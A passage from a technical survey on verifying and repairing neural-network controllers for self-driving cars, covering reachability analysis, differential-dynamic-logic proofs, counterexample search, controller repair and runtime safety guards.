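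The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables and neurons. The docking problem has only four state variables and 512 neurons, but no tool has solved it in full. Its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft, which Sasaki and colleagues consider the main obstacle. For a drone with twelve state variables and 192 neurons, CORA finished in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour to solve the same problem. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although the controller appeared correct in simulations, and succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundred times narrower.

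Splitting takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Cutting each of two ranges into eight gives 64 pieces, but doing this for six ranges gives 262,144. Recent progress has been mostly in speed. Between 2025 and 2026, the list of solved problems hardly changed, but JuliaReach cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Faster methods: proof or estimate?

A verifier that ran in milliseconds could check a car's plans while the car drives. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) use examples from a conventional reachability program to train a second neural network to predict reachable sets for a vehicle model with six state variables. Given the current ranges for position, speed, heading and control signals, the network returns the ranges for the next step. A program then checks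 whether the areas the vehicles could occupy overlap.

The predicted set is an estimate, so it may not contain every reachable state even if it closely matches the conventional program's results on test cases. A set that is a few centimetres too small can miss a collision. The method also checks a proposed control signal rather than a neural controller. It could still help pick out dangerous plans early, with a sound tool to confirm the ones that look safe.

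The method in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) gives a proof and favors tighter sets over speed. It works backward from the collision, computing for each state how close the system will come to failure if every disturbance and measurement error is as bad as possible. States where this value is zero or less are dangerous. If the controller is a neural network, a bounding tool supplies the range of its outputs at each state, which makes the answer conservative but still sound. Programs usually solve the underlying equation on a grid, so a strict guarantee must also account for the grid's numerical error, and the computation required rises steeply with each extra state variable. The case studies involve a taxiing aircraft and a rover, not cars in traffic.

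A third option is to choose a controller whose output needs no bounding. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into boxes and assign one fixed action to each. The command within a box is known exactly, so only the equations of motion still have to be over-approximated. The analysis yields a proof, and the controller can still be trained with gradient-based methods. However, the set of reachable states may spread over many boxes, and the verifier then has to follow the part in each box separately. The paper is mainly about repairing such a controller after it fails a check.

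### Beyond the first few seconds

All the proofs in the competition cover a fixed length of time, which is five seconds for the cruise controller. A reachability computation can sometimes extend its result to unlimited time. If the set of states reachable after one step lies entirely inside the set before it, every later set does too, so the earlier set is an invariant. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues noted in 2022 that none of the competing tools used this test. Kresse and colleagues include it in their procedure.

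In practice, the over-approximation often makes the set grow slightly in some direction at every step, so it never fits inside the previous one and the check fails, however safe the controller is. Ivanov and colleagues avoid one long computation by dividing a racing car's track into segments and proving that the car ends each segment in a state from which it can safely begin the next. A motorway has no natural segments, but the stopping-distance condition for car-following can play the same role.

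## Proving a safe range of actions and checking the network against it

A follower that always leaves itself room to stop never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. One proof covers every controller that does this, and it doesn't require examining any network. The proof defines a safe action range for each state, called a control envelope in the literature, which is the set of actions proved to keep the car safe from that state. A separate check then establishes whether a particular network always chooses actions within that range.

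### A car that sets its own speed

Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position *p* on a line must stay above zero, as if there were a wall at zero. The controller sets the velocity *v* directly, with immediate effect, at least once every *T* seconds. The safe range contains every velocity for which

*p* + *Tv* > 0.

They state the claim in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A program in this logic can set a variable, pick an arbitrary value, test a condition, follow a differential equation for a while, or repeat a step. Square brackets around a program mean that what follows holds after every possible run of it. In words, the claim is:

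*T* > 0 and *p* > 0 → [(pick any *v* with *p* + *Tv* > 0; move at *v* for at most *T* seconds)\*] *p* > 0.

The asterisk stands for any number of repetitions, so the claim has no time limit. The proof uses the invariant *p* > 0:

1. Every permitted start has *p* > 0.
2. Suppose *p* > 0 and the controller picks a velocity in the safe range. After *t* seconds, the car is at *p* + *tv*. If *v* is zero or positive, the position has not fallen. If *v* is negative, the position is lowest at the end of the period, where it is *p* + *Tv*, which is still above zero.
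3. The next decision therefore also starts with *p* > 0, and by induction so does every later one.

The controller always has a safe choice, because *v* = 0 passes the test at every positive position.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks such a proof step by step but cannot always find one by itself. Fulton and Platzer note that claims of this form are undecidable in general, so developers build the proofs by hand with some automated help.

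### From the proof to a condition on one decision

The proof covers infinitely many controllers but says nothing yet about a given piece of software. A method called ModelPlex makes the connection. It turns the controller part of the proved program into a formula that compares the values just before a decision with those just after it. For the toy car, with a plus sign marking the values afterwards, the formula is

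*p*⁺ = *p*, *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0 and *t*⁺ = 0.

Under the formula, the controller may not change the position directly, must choose a new velocity in the safe range, and must restart the clock. ModelPlex derives the formula with the rules of the logic, so the safety proof covers any decision that satisfies it.

Software can evaluate this formula while the car drives. It can also serve as a specification for a network before the car drives at all, which is the idea of VerSAILLE, introduced by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Their theorem requires the network's action to satisfy the ModelPlex formula at every state in the invariant. If it does, the car driven by the network is safe for unlimited time. For the toy car, the network must satisfy

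*p* > 0 → *p* + *Tv*⁺ > 0.

This concerns only the network's inputs and outputs at a single moment. It contains no differential equation because the earlier proof dealt with the motion.

A network that outputs *v*⁺ = −ReLU(*p* − 1) keeps the car still within a metre of the wall and otherwise drives it towards the wall at *p* − 1 metres per second. If *T* is 1 second, *p* + *Tv*⁺ equals *p* when the car is within a metre and exactly 1 when it is further away, so the network passes. If *T* is 1.5 seconds, the expression becomes 1.5 − 0.5*p* beyond one metre, which is zero or negative at 3 metres or more. At 4 metres, the car drives at 3 m/s and would cover 4.5 metres before its velocity could change again. A verifier should return all distances of 3 metres or more as counterexamples.

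### How NCubeV searches the network

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions joined in a simple standard form. Real driving conditions contain squared speeds, from the braking distances, and many nested cases. Teuber and colleagues built a tool for them, now called NCubeV, which works in four stages:

1. It encloses each curved boundary in the condition between pieces of straight line.
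2. It divides the inputs into parts on which the same linear constraints hold, and writes one query for each part.
3. It passes the queries to an existing verifier for ReLU networks, which returns regions of possible violations. On each region, every neuron is fixed as on or off, so the network is a single linear formula.
4. It replaces the network by that formula and uses exact arithmetic to decide whether the region contains a violation of the original, curved condition.

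The division into parts speeds up the check. In an aircraft example, Teuber and colleagues estimate that a straightforward rewriting of the condition could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while their method needed about 19,000. The last stage removes false alarms caused by the straight-line approximation, so within fixed ranges for the inputs and outputs, the tool reports a violation exactly when there is one. The reachability tools in the previous section lack this guarantee, because they may return "not shown safe" for a safe controller.

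### The proof for highway driving

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to the ABZ 2025 conference case study, in which a neural network drives on a simulated highway. They used the single-lane model described earlier, and its stopping-position condition defines the safe range.

The invariant must also hold between decisions, so Prebet and colleagues replace *T* in the condition with the time left until the next decision. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with the earlier values of 5 and 8 m/s² for braking, one second of reaction time and a car length of 5 m. The follower decides to coast when the gap is just over 68.75 m, and the lead car brakes fully at once. After 0.4 seconds, the gap is just over 68.11 m and the lead car has slowed to 26.8 m/s. The follower may coast for another 0.6 seconds, or 18 m, so the invariant requires a gap of more than 90 + 18 − 44.89 + 5 = 68.11 m, which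 the actual gap still exceeds by the same margin as before.

The proof keeps the constants as letters, so it holds for any reaction time, car length or braking strength that meets the stated assumptions. The case study's network outputs three numbers, for braking, idling and accelerating, rather than an acceleration. The controller takes the action with the largest number, and ties go to the slower action. Prebet and colleagues proved that a controller of this kind, restricted to safe choices, can only do what the general controller could do, so the safety proof also applies to it.

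The ModelPlex formula also includes the clock and the current acceleration, which the network does not observe. The formula was simplified, and the shorter version was proved equivalent under the assumptions that the surrounding software carries out the chosen action correctly and that the controlled car is the one behind. When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the shorter formula always allows braking inside the invariant, but it allows idling only if the gap between the cars is above 68.75 m and accelerating only if it is above 103.75 m. The verifier searches for any state in which the network's largest output belongs to a forbidden action.

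### A network with no crashes in its own simulator

Both networks in the study were trained by reinforcement learning in highway-env, the simulator supplied with the case study. The larger one has two layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and Prebet and colleagues saw no crashes when they ran it 1,000 times in the simulator's default traffic.

They then checked the network with NCubeV for two cars. After 3.6 hours, the tool had returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each with one representative state from which a simulation can start. In default traffic, simulations from these states produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the lead car made an emergency stop, there were 3,593 crashes.

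Each region contains a state in which the network picks an action not proved safe, but simulations started there may not end in a crash. The condition assumes the hardest braking by the lead car, the longest delay and the weakest brakes, and most simulated runs are less severe. Even so, default traffic produced hundreds of crashes from starts in these regions, after 1,000 random runs had produced none. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator draws its starting positions from a small part of the permitted set.

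They also ran the network from 1,000 random starts inside the invariant, with the lead car braking and the follower limited to the weakest braking in the specification. The network crashed in 99.6 percent of the runs. The table compares the network alone with two versions that use the ModelPlex condition while driving. The monitor brakes whenever the network chooses an action that is not proved safe. The shield picks the action the network rates highest among those proved safe. The reward is the score used in training.

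| Controller | Reward, default traffic | Crashes, default traffic | Reward, braking leader | Crashes, braking leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| With monitor | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| With shield | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

In default traffic, the monitor reduces reward somewhat but the shield does not, probably because the shield can let the car idle where the monitor makes it brake. The car idled in 6.3 percent of time steps with the shield and never with the monitor.

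The zeros are test results, although a theorem supports the design. The monitor was written in Python and lacked the verified translation into machine code that its design normally includes. The shield was also looser than designed. It was meant to restrict the network only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, but in early experiments the simulator departed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state lies in the invariant. They also had to widen its speed limits, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

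### Retraining with emergency braking

For a second attempt, they changed the training so that at least 80 percent of the starts satisfied the invariant. In each control round, each of the other cars had a 15 percent chance of beginning an emergency stop, so about 80 percent of them would have begun one after ten rounds. They trained for up to 40,000 steps instead of 20,000 and kept the best network, which appeared after 22,000. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the work of listing counterexamples grows exponentially with network size. Finally, they assumed that every car brakes at exactly 5 m/s².

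The retrained network did not crash in 1,000 random runs behind a braking lead car. Verification took 1.9 hours and still returned 11,059 regions. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in default traffic and 8,713 with a braking lead car.

Both results can be true of the same network. A controller that crashes on average once in 10,000 random runs has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a crash. The verifier takes into account even states that the simulator would rarely produce, because it doesn't rely on sampling.

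The increase from 538 crashes to 4,852 doesn't show that the retraining made the network worse, because the two checks differed. The earlier check involved two cars and the later one two to five, which adds inputs and therefore more situations in which the network can go wrong. The checks also made different assumptions about braking. The number of regions also depends on how the neurons divide the state space, so one large dangerous area may count as a single region in one network and as hundreds in another. It would have been fairer to compare the share of the invariant that the regions cover, but nobody measured it. The only hint of improvement from roughly comparable tests comes from the random test behind a braking car, and even there the follower's brakes were set differently.

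### What went wrong in training

The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers devised to study traffic congestion. Cars that follow this model rarely brake hard, so the larger network's training included almost no emergency stops by the car ahead. The simulator also let the network brake with full power every time, while the specification guarantees only a weaker minimum, so training did not require the longer following distance that weaker brakes need.

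Teuber and colleagues had found the same problem in a network they trained to steer an airship in wind. The network performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, because it could not handle unlikely gusts.

Another fault affected the driving networks supplied with the case study. According to the written specification, "brake" always slows the car. In the simulator's configuration for those networks, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" set the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. "Faster" could likewise slow the car. A safety proof that relies on braking doesn't apply to such a car. Prebet and colleagues found the fault by inspecting the configuration and switched to direct braking before training the two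 networks described above, so the fault doesn't explain those networks' crashes.

They also replayed the retrained network's crashes with the car braking fully from the start. The proof guarantees that this prevents a collision, but 181 of the runs in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking lead car still ended in one. This happened because the simulator advances the cars in discrete time steps (Euler's method) instead of solving the equations of motion exactly.

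Suppose each car brakes at 5 m/s², but its speed is updated only ten times per second and stays constant between updates. A car travelling at 30 m/s then takes 91.5 m to stop instead of 90 m, and one at 10 m/s takes 10.5 m instead of 10 m. A fast car following a slow one therefore closes the gap by an extra metre, which is enough to create a crash if the true margin is less than a metre. At a hundred updates per second, the gap closes by only an extra 10 cm.

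With finer steps, braking avoided these crashes, but the network still crashed from almost all of the same starting points. The time step therefore explains very few of the thousands of failures. It might still do some harm in training, since a network that brakes correctly near the limit could receive the penalty for a collision.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, in its current form, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers. The evidence is strong for the default traffic, which lacks emergency stops, because that gap matches the failures. The evidence is weaker for the retrained network, which encountered emergency stops and still failed. That network was also much smaller and only briefly trained, so the study cannot show how much each of these factors and the simulator contributed to the failures.

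They also admit treating the model as correct and the simulator as wrong whenever the two disagreed. For the brake action, the written specification supports this choice. Without such a document, an engineer who found the same mismatch would not know whether to change the simulator or write a new proof.

### Compared with computing reachable sets

The reachability proofs in the previous section cover a fixed time horizon, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes the number of time steps in its definition of the problem. With a proved safe range of actions, the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the trip.

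Teuber and colleagues argue that running the older tools for longer would not produce this result, because of their approximation errors. If a following car has 1 cm more than its minimum stopping gap, it can brake safely and will end up 1 cm from a collision. Any computed set of reachable positions that is more than 1 cm too large will include the collision. Over-approximation therefore cannot cover every state from which the car can still avoid a collision, because that requires being exact at the boundary.

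A network gives sensible outputs only on the range of values it saw in training, so the theorem allows engineers to restrict the proof to that range. The guarantee for unlimited time then covers only runs that stay within it. For a cruise controller, Teuber and colleagues used gaps of up to 100 m. If the follower falls 120 m behind and later catches up, the proof does not cover what the network does in between.

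The network check does not model the car's motion, so longer trips take no extra computation and small errors cannot build up. But it must cover the whole invariant at once, whereas the cruise-control benchmark starts each car within a speed band of 0.2 m/s. This makes the check slow for networks of any size. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLU neurons. The larger highway network has 512, but its check produced a list of counterexamples, which usually takes longer to compute than a proof of safety.

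Unlike a reachability computation, this method needs someone to find the safe range and the invariant, and then to guide the theorem prover. KeYmaera X replays the eight proofs behind the highway study in about three minutes, but people had to write the scripts it follows. The longest script only simplifies the condition into a form suitable for the network check. Car-following is also an easy case, because the stopping distance is simple to write down. The competition's cruise-control model includes lag and air drag, which reachability tools can handle without new ideas from the user. With this method, someone would have to rederive the stopping condition and prove it again.

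In return, a developer who retrains the network or fits weaker brakes can reuse the safety proof and has to repeat only the network check.

Some of this skilled work may eventually be automated. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) combines the two routes by using reachable sets over a short horizon to construct an invariant, then proving in differential dynamic logic that the resulting safe range holds for all time. A person no longer has to guess the invariant, but the computation still has to find one large enough to be useful.

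### Networks that passed

This method's clearest successes so far are with aircraft. Teuber and colleagues checked networks for a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is active. They took the safe range from an earlier published proof. A collision here means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft.

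For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight cases passed: the ones where the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". The proofs took 21 and 17 minutes. For "do not climb", the straight-line approximation alone would have left false alarms, so the proof needed the exact last stage. The other six cases were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each, and listing them took roughly four to five and a half hours. In one example, the network's advice changes from a climb to a steep descent, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later.

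The two proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict", as earlier work did, and assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples in those two cases as well.

They also applied the tool to cruise-control networks, where it either finished the proof or listed all the counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds. This problem is much easier than the one in the highway study because the lead car in the model holds a constant speed. *Vancomycert* (2026), a later medical system for drug dosing, similarly splits its safety argument into a check of the network and a separate proof of an invariant.

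None of these controllers learned from human drivers. A controller trained to imitate them would have to choose a safe action in every state of the invariant, including near-collisions, to pass the same check. Teuber and colleagues say the bottleneck in applying their method further is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

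## What to do when the check fails

Both highway networks in the previous section failed their checks, as did most of the aircraft networks. A check can fail because the controller is unsafe, because the analysis was too loose, or because the permitted starts include some from which no controller could avoid a collision. The developer first has to find out which of these happened. If the controller is unsafe, the developer can change it or add a component that overrides its dangerous commands.

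### Is the failure real?

The easiest test is a simulation. The developer picks a state from the set that failed the check, gives the lead car the worst behaviour the model allows, and lets the controller drive. A crash in an accurate simulation shows that the failure is real, but the failure may still be real if the run ends without a crash.

Splitting the set of starting states and checking each piece separately narrows down where the failure is. Suppose the lead car holds its speed and the follower brakes at its maximum of 4 m/s². The starting states cover gaps of 40 to 64 m and closing speeds of 10 to 20 m/s. A follower closing at 20 m/s gains 20²/8 = 50 m on the lead car before their speeds match, which is more than the smallest gap, so the check fails. Halving both ranges gives four pieces, and three of them pass. The fourth, with gaps of 40 to 52 m and closing speeds of 15 to 20 m/s,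 contains a real crash: a follower that starts 40 m behind and closing at 20 m/s hits the lead car after 2.8 seconds, still closing at 8.9 m/s.

This follower was already braking as hard as it could, so no change to the controller would help. The mistake is in the permitted starting states, and the developer has to remove from the claim any from which a crash is unavoidable. A good general test for this is to replay the crash with full braking from the start, as Prebet and colleagues did for their highway network.

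Other false alarms come from the way a verifier stores its sets of states. ReachECO, a repair tool by Kresse and colleagues, works on controllers that assign one fixed action to each box-shaped cell of states. To save computation, it merges all the sets in the same cell into one enclosing box. Suppose one set has gaps of 20 to 21 m and closing speeds of 10 to 11 m/s, and another has gaps of 33 to 34 m and closing speeds of 15 to 16 m/s. With braking at 4 m/s², the first needs at most 15.1 m to stop closing and the second at most 32 m, so both are safe. But the enclosing box also contains a state that is in neither set, a gap of 20 m with a closing speed of 16 m/s, which leads to a crash.

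When a merged box fails the check, ReachECO goes back one step and replays the original sets separately. If the alarm disappears, the tool stops merging in that cell at that time step. Before it accepts a violation, it also divides each control period into 100 segments instead of 10, which tightens its bounds on the motion between decisions. An alarm that remains after these steps can still be false.

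### Retraining on counterexamples

The obvious way to fix a real failure is to add the counterexamples to the training data, each with a safe action as its target, then retrain and check again. This loop may never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that it ends for very simple models, such as linear regression and single ReLU neurons, if the requirement is also linear, but that for neural networks it can run forever when the requirement covers an unbounded set of inputs. Gaps and speeds in car-following are bounded, so the second result does not apply there, but no theorem guarantees that the loop will end. In the paper's experiments it ended, even with verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample they found.

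Retraining can also cause failures from starts that previously passed, because changing a parameter usually changes the controller's behaviour in many states. For example, making the constant *C*₁ eight times as large in the Helly law that crashed earlier prevents that crash, and the gap never falls below about 25 m. But when the lead car is pulling away at 5 m/s, the *C*₁ term now adds 1.7 m/s² of acceleration instead of 0.2. Whether this is dangerous depends on what the lead car does next, so the developer has to check every start again.

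Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, tried to prevent such losses. They divide the starting states into regions and use a verifier to find those from which the controller provably succeeds. They then make small random changes to the network's parameters and keep mainly those that help a failing region. A steep penalty protects the regions that had passed. At the end, the verifier checks all regions again.

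The method preserved the verified regions in both case studies. It repaired 81.4 percent of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle, but only 23.5 percent for Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A partial repair may be acceptable for a robot that can choose where to start. A car on a motorway has to handle whatever situations it meets, so the regions that still fail need another remedy.

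### Changing only the cells that matter

ReachECO leaves most of the controller unchanged. The experiments of Kresse and colleagues use quantised controllers built from small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. All of these controllers learned by reinforcement learning, not by copying a human driver.

The tool first runs an ordinary reachability analysis forward in time. When a set touches a collision, the action to blame may lie several decisions earlier. Suppose the lead car holds its speed, and the follower decides once a second, can brake at 4 m/s² and is closing at 10 m/s. The faulty controller coasts, so the gap shrinks from 21 m to 11 m and then to 1 m, and the analysis finds a collision in the next second. ReachECO then searches backward:

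1. At 1 m, full braking would still close the gap by 8 m in the next second, so it is too late.
2. At 11 m, full braking leaves a gap of 3 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s after one second. The follower then gains another 4 m, so this is too late as well.
3. At 21 m, full braking leaves 13 m after one second and 9 m after two, and the gap never falls below 8.5 m.

The repair must therefore change the action at 21 m and keep the follower braking in the cells it passes through next. A repair based on one-step lookahead would have forbidden coasting only at 1 m, where no action helps any more.

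The search works with boxes of states, so an action counts as safe only if it works from every state in the box and every box it leads to also has a safe action. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that meets all the requirements and stays close to the original controller. If no such assignment exists, the search goes back further. After each repair, the forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect, because the patched controller may steer the car into cells it never reached before.

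The finished patch is a small circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there, and zero everywhere else. Kresse and colleagues prove that the search always ends and that any controller it returns is safe in the model. The search may instead end with "unknown", for instance because the sets are too loose or none of the actions it tried works.

The cruise-control test of ReachECO has a lead car at constant speed and covers about 96 percent of the states in which the follower is less than 100 m behind, closing in, and still able to avoid a crash. Before the repair, the five controllers crashed in 12 to 33 percent of sampled runs. ReachECO repaired all five and certified them over an unlimited time horizon, in about 19 seconds when given only the set of collision states.

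For that figure, the researchers supplied full braking as the only replacement action, so the tool had to work out when to brake but not which action to take. On a smaller problem, with gaps of up to 30 m and eleven candidate actions, it took 163 seconds. This fell to 29 seconds when the tool recorded states from which every action leads to a crash, to avoid searching them again. With gaps of up to 100 m, searching all eleven actions was not feasible. The cars are also unrealistic, since the follower can brake at 100 m/s² and needs only 4.5 m to lose a closing speed of 30 m/s.

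Kresse and colleagues compared several remedies on this problem. Some require the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, which is known here but not for most systems. Among the rival methods, REASSURE adds local patches to ReLU networks, and STLGym continues reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping a safe distance.

| Remedy | Known in advance | Certified | Time (s) | States with a changed action (%) |
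|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | All hopeless states | Yes | 2 | 8.2 |
| Retraining, quantised controllers | All hopeless states | Yes | 25 | 96.9 |
| Retraining, ReLU network | All hopeless states | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8 |
| REASSURE, ReLU network | All hopeless states | Verifier can't read the patched network | 88 | 1.2 |
| ReachECO | Collisions only | Yes | 19 | 12.6 |
| STLGym, ReLU network | Collisions only | No, still crashed in tests | 47 | 41.4 |

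Retraining produced certified controllers here, so it can work when a verifier supplies the counterexamples and someone knows the right action for each. But retraining changed the quantised controllers almost everywhere. For a controller meant to drive like a human, such a change could undo much of what it had learned. The rows are only roughly comparable, because the ReLU network started out safer and the developers of ReachECO ran all the tests.

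In a separate test, a small car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 samples, yet the analysis found a possible violation after three time steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Sampled runs almost never reach some of those cells, and Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original failure was real but rare or a false alarm. The answer hardly matters for such a small patch, because changing the action in a few rarely visited cells does little harm even if the old action was safe.

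The tool also certified three quantised controllers for spacecraft docking, a problem that no tool in the ARCH competition had solved in full. These controllers were the researchers' own, not the competition's network. One needed no changes, another needed five cells changed, and the third needed 3,309, less than a thousandth of a percent of its cells. All these systems have at most four state variables, and the backward search requires much more computation when the decision that causes the crash comes many steps before it.

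### Guards that override the controller

A runtime guard checks the controller's commands while the car drives and leaves the controller unchanged. The oldest such design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened. The headway rule that made Lin and colleagues' cruise controller pass its check is a guard of this type.

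*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this kind of switching from two other designs. A shield rejects an unsafe command or replaces it with a permitted one, and a safety filter changes the command as little as possible. The difference shows up when two cars travel at 30 m/s with 60 m between their centres. As before, the follower is 5 m long, decides once a second and can brake at 5 m/s², while the lead car can brake at 8 m/s². Coasting requires 68.75 m, so if the learned controller wants to coast, the guard has to step in:

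- A Simplex guard hands over to the fallback, which brakes at 5 m/s².
- A shield that can choose only between braking, idling and accelerating, like the one on the highway network, also has to brake at 5 m/s². With more choices it could brake less.
- A safety filter brakes at about 1.4 m/s², the gentlest braking that still leaves room to stop after the next decision.

All three need a fallback that still works when it is needed. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle and needs 90 m to stop. A guard that waits until 90 m remain will fail if the brakes respond late. If the guard checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, the learned controller could accelerate at 5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, and the car would need 108.5 m in total to stop. The guard must therefore act while at least 108.5 m remain, before the situation looks urgent.

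The fallback must also remain sufficient to prevent a collision while the car carries it out. For this, Wang and colleagues require that the free road ahead shrink no faster than the car's braking distance. An oncoming vehicle violates this condition because it keeps shortening the free road even after the car has stopped.

### Online verification

On a busy road with several lanes and pedestrians, nobody can work out a safe action for every situation in advance. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, verify each planned movement just before the car makes it. Their guard sits between the planner, which may be a learned one, and the controller that follows the plan. It repeats four steps:

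1. It computes every position that each nearby road user could legally reach over the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the intended plan and adds an emergency manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state.
3. It checks that the car cannot overlap with any of the predicted positions, even allowing for disturbances and inexact steering.
4. If the combined plan passes, the car follows its first part. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre stored from the previous round.

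In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s has 125 m of clear road and needs 90 m for an emergency stop. It must therefore begin the stop within the next 35 m, or about 1.2 seconds. The guard searches for the latest point at which the stop can safely begin, to interfere with the intended plan as little as possible.

The safety argument is by induction, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states it for a similar planner that deals with hidden road users. The car starts with a safe plan. At each later step, it either finds a new plan that includes its own safe fallback or follows the one it already has. The argument assumes that the first plan is safe and that the predicted sets include everything the other road users can do.

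In a highway example from Pek and colleagues, a car in the next lane might cut in, so the stored manoeuvre swerves onto the hard shoulder. In a town example, a pedestrian steps into the road on a red light and the car stops in time. The computation took 16 milliseconds in the first example and 14 in the second. Plans stay usable because the guard predicts only legal behaviour. If someone breaks a rule, the guard stops assuming legal behaviour from that person in later predictions, but the stored manoeuvre may still depend on that assumption.

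In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) call the resulting property "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. They tested the guard in critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The car executed only safe plans, even when its planner ignored all other road users. This is strong evidence that the guard doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the tests were simulations built from drives in Munich, and the guard looked three to six seconds ahead. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an earlier version on a real car.

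A short look-ahead can miss an unavoidable crash, so later work explicitly restricts the state in which a manoeuvre may end. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving actions chosen by a large language model, requires each emergency plan to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. On a highway, for example, a cruise controller that has been separately proved safe can take over when the plan ends. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires every driving behaviour to supply both a normal plan and an emergency plan.

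Some fallbacks have not been verified in this way. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that brakes cautiously when none of its plans passes the safety check, and acknowledges that this braking lacks the assurance of a checked plan.

### What a guard changes in the proof

If engineers add a guard, the proof covers the car with its guard but not the learned controller alone, which may be as dangerous as before. They can retrain or replace that controller without a new safety proof, but if they reuse it in a car without the guard, they have no guarantee. If they repair the controller instead, the proof covers the controller itself and still holds when they reuse it, as long as the model of the car and traffic still applies.

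Pek and colleagues argue that this is a major practical advantage because only the guard would need certification under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Their prototypes have a few thousand lines of code, few enough for tools to check whether the software meets its specification. The emergency manoeuvre is stored in a separate memory, so the car can still carry it out if the main computer fails.

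But a proof about a guard also applies only to a model, and tests can show where the model differs from the system being tested. In *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance*, Genin, Dietrich and colleagues describe a formally verified fallback that rules out collisions by allowing for uncertainty in how the car and the obstacles move. For demanding simulations, however, they claim only that it "significantly reduces" the number of collisions. Any remaining crash must come from an assumption in the proof that did not hold or from an error in the implementation.

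### Overcautious driving and frequent takeovers

A guard that stops the car at every doubt would be safe and useless. Better calculation can avoid part of this. Wang and colleagues derive the highest speed a car may reach before it has to brake for an obstacle at distance *F*. From speed *V*, with acceleration *a* and braking *b*, it is

√((2*abF* + *bV*²)/(*a* + *b*)).

A car is travelling at 20 m/s with 100 m of free road ahead. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², it may speed up to 25 m/s before braking to a stop. It covers 37.5 m while accelerating and 62.5 m while braking, which uses all 100 m. A simpler guard that forbade any acceleration near an obstacle would leave some of this road unused without making the car safer in the model.

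Frequent takeovers are also a problem because passengers feel every switch. Suppose the guard brakes until the gap is just large enough, then returns control to a controller that tends to follow more closely. The controller closes in, and the guard brakes again. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes using the guard's interventions as training data. The method adjusts the controller to avoid the unsafe states on its own while changing its original behaviour as little as possible. The guard then intervenes less often, and it can stay in place in case the retraining introduces new errors.

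When the guard takes over from a controller cloned from human driving, it can also leave the car in a situation that rarely appears in the recordings the controller was trained on, such as standing still on a motorway after an emergency stop. The guard can still prevent a collision, but it cannot make the controller drive away sensibly.

### A guard must see the obstacle

A guard checks the plan against the obstacles that appear in its input. If the planner and the guard both rely on a camera that misses a stopped lorry, the planner will drive on and the guard will accept the plan. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that the layers use partly independent evidence, so that a single fault does not disable both.

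Separate sensing can also make a car too cautious, when the guard detects an obstacle that isn't there or is in another lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) let the guard use lane information from the learned system, under restrictions meant to preserve safety. The guard could then place many of the faulty detections outside the car's lane, and it often released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop.

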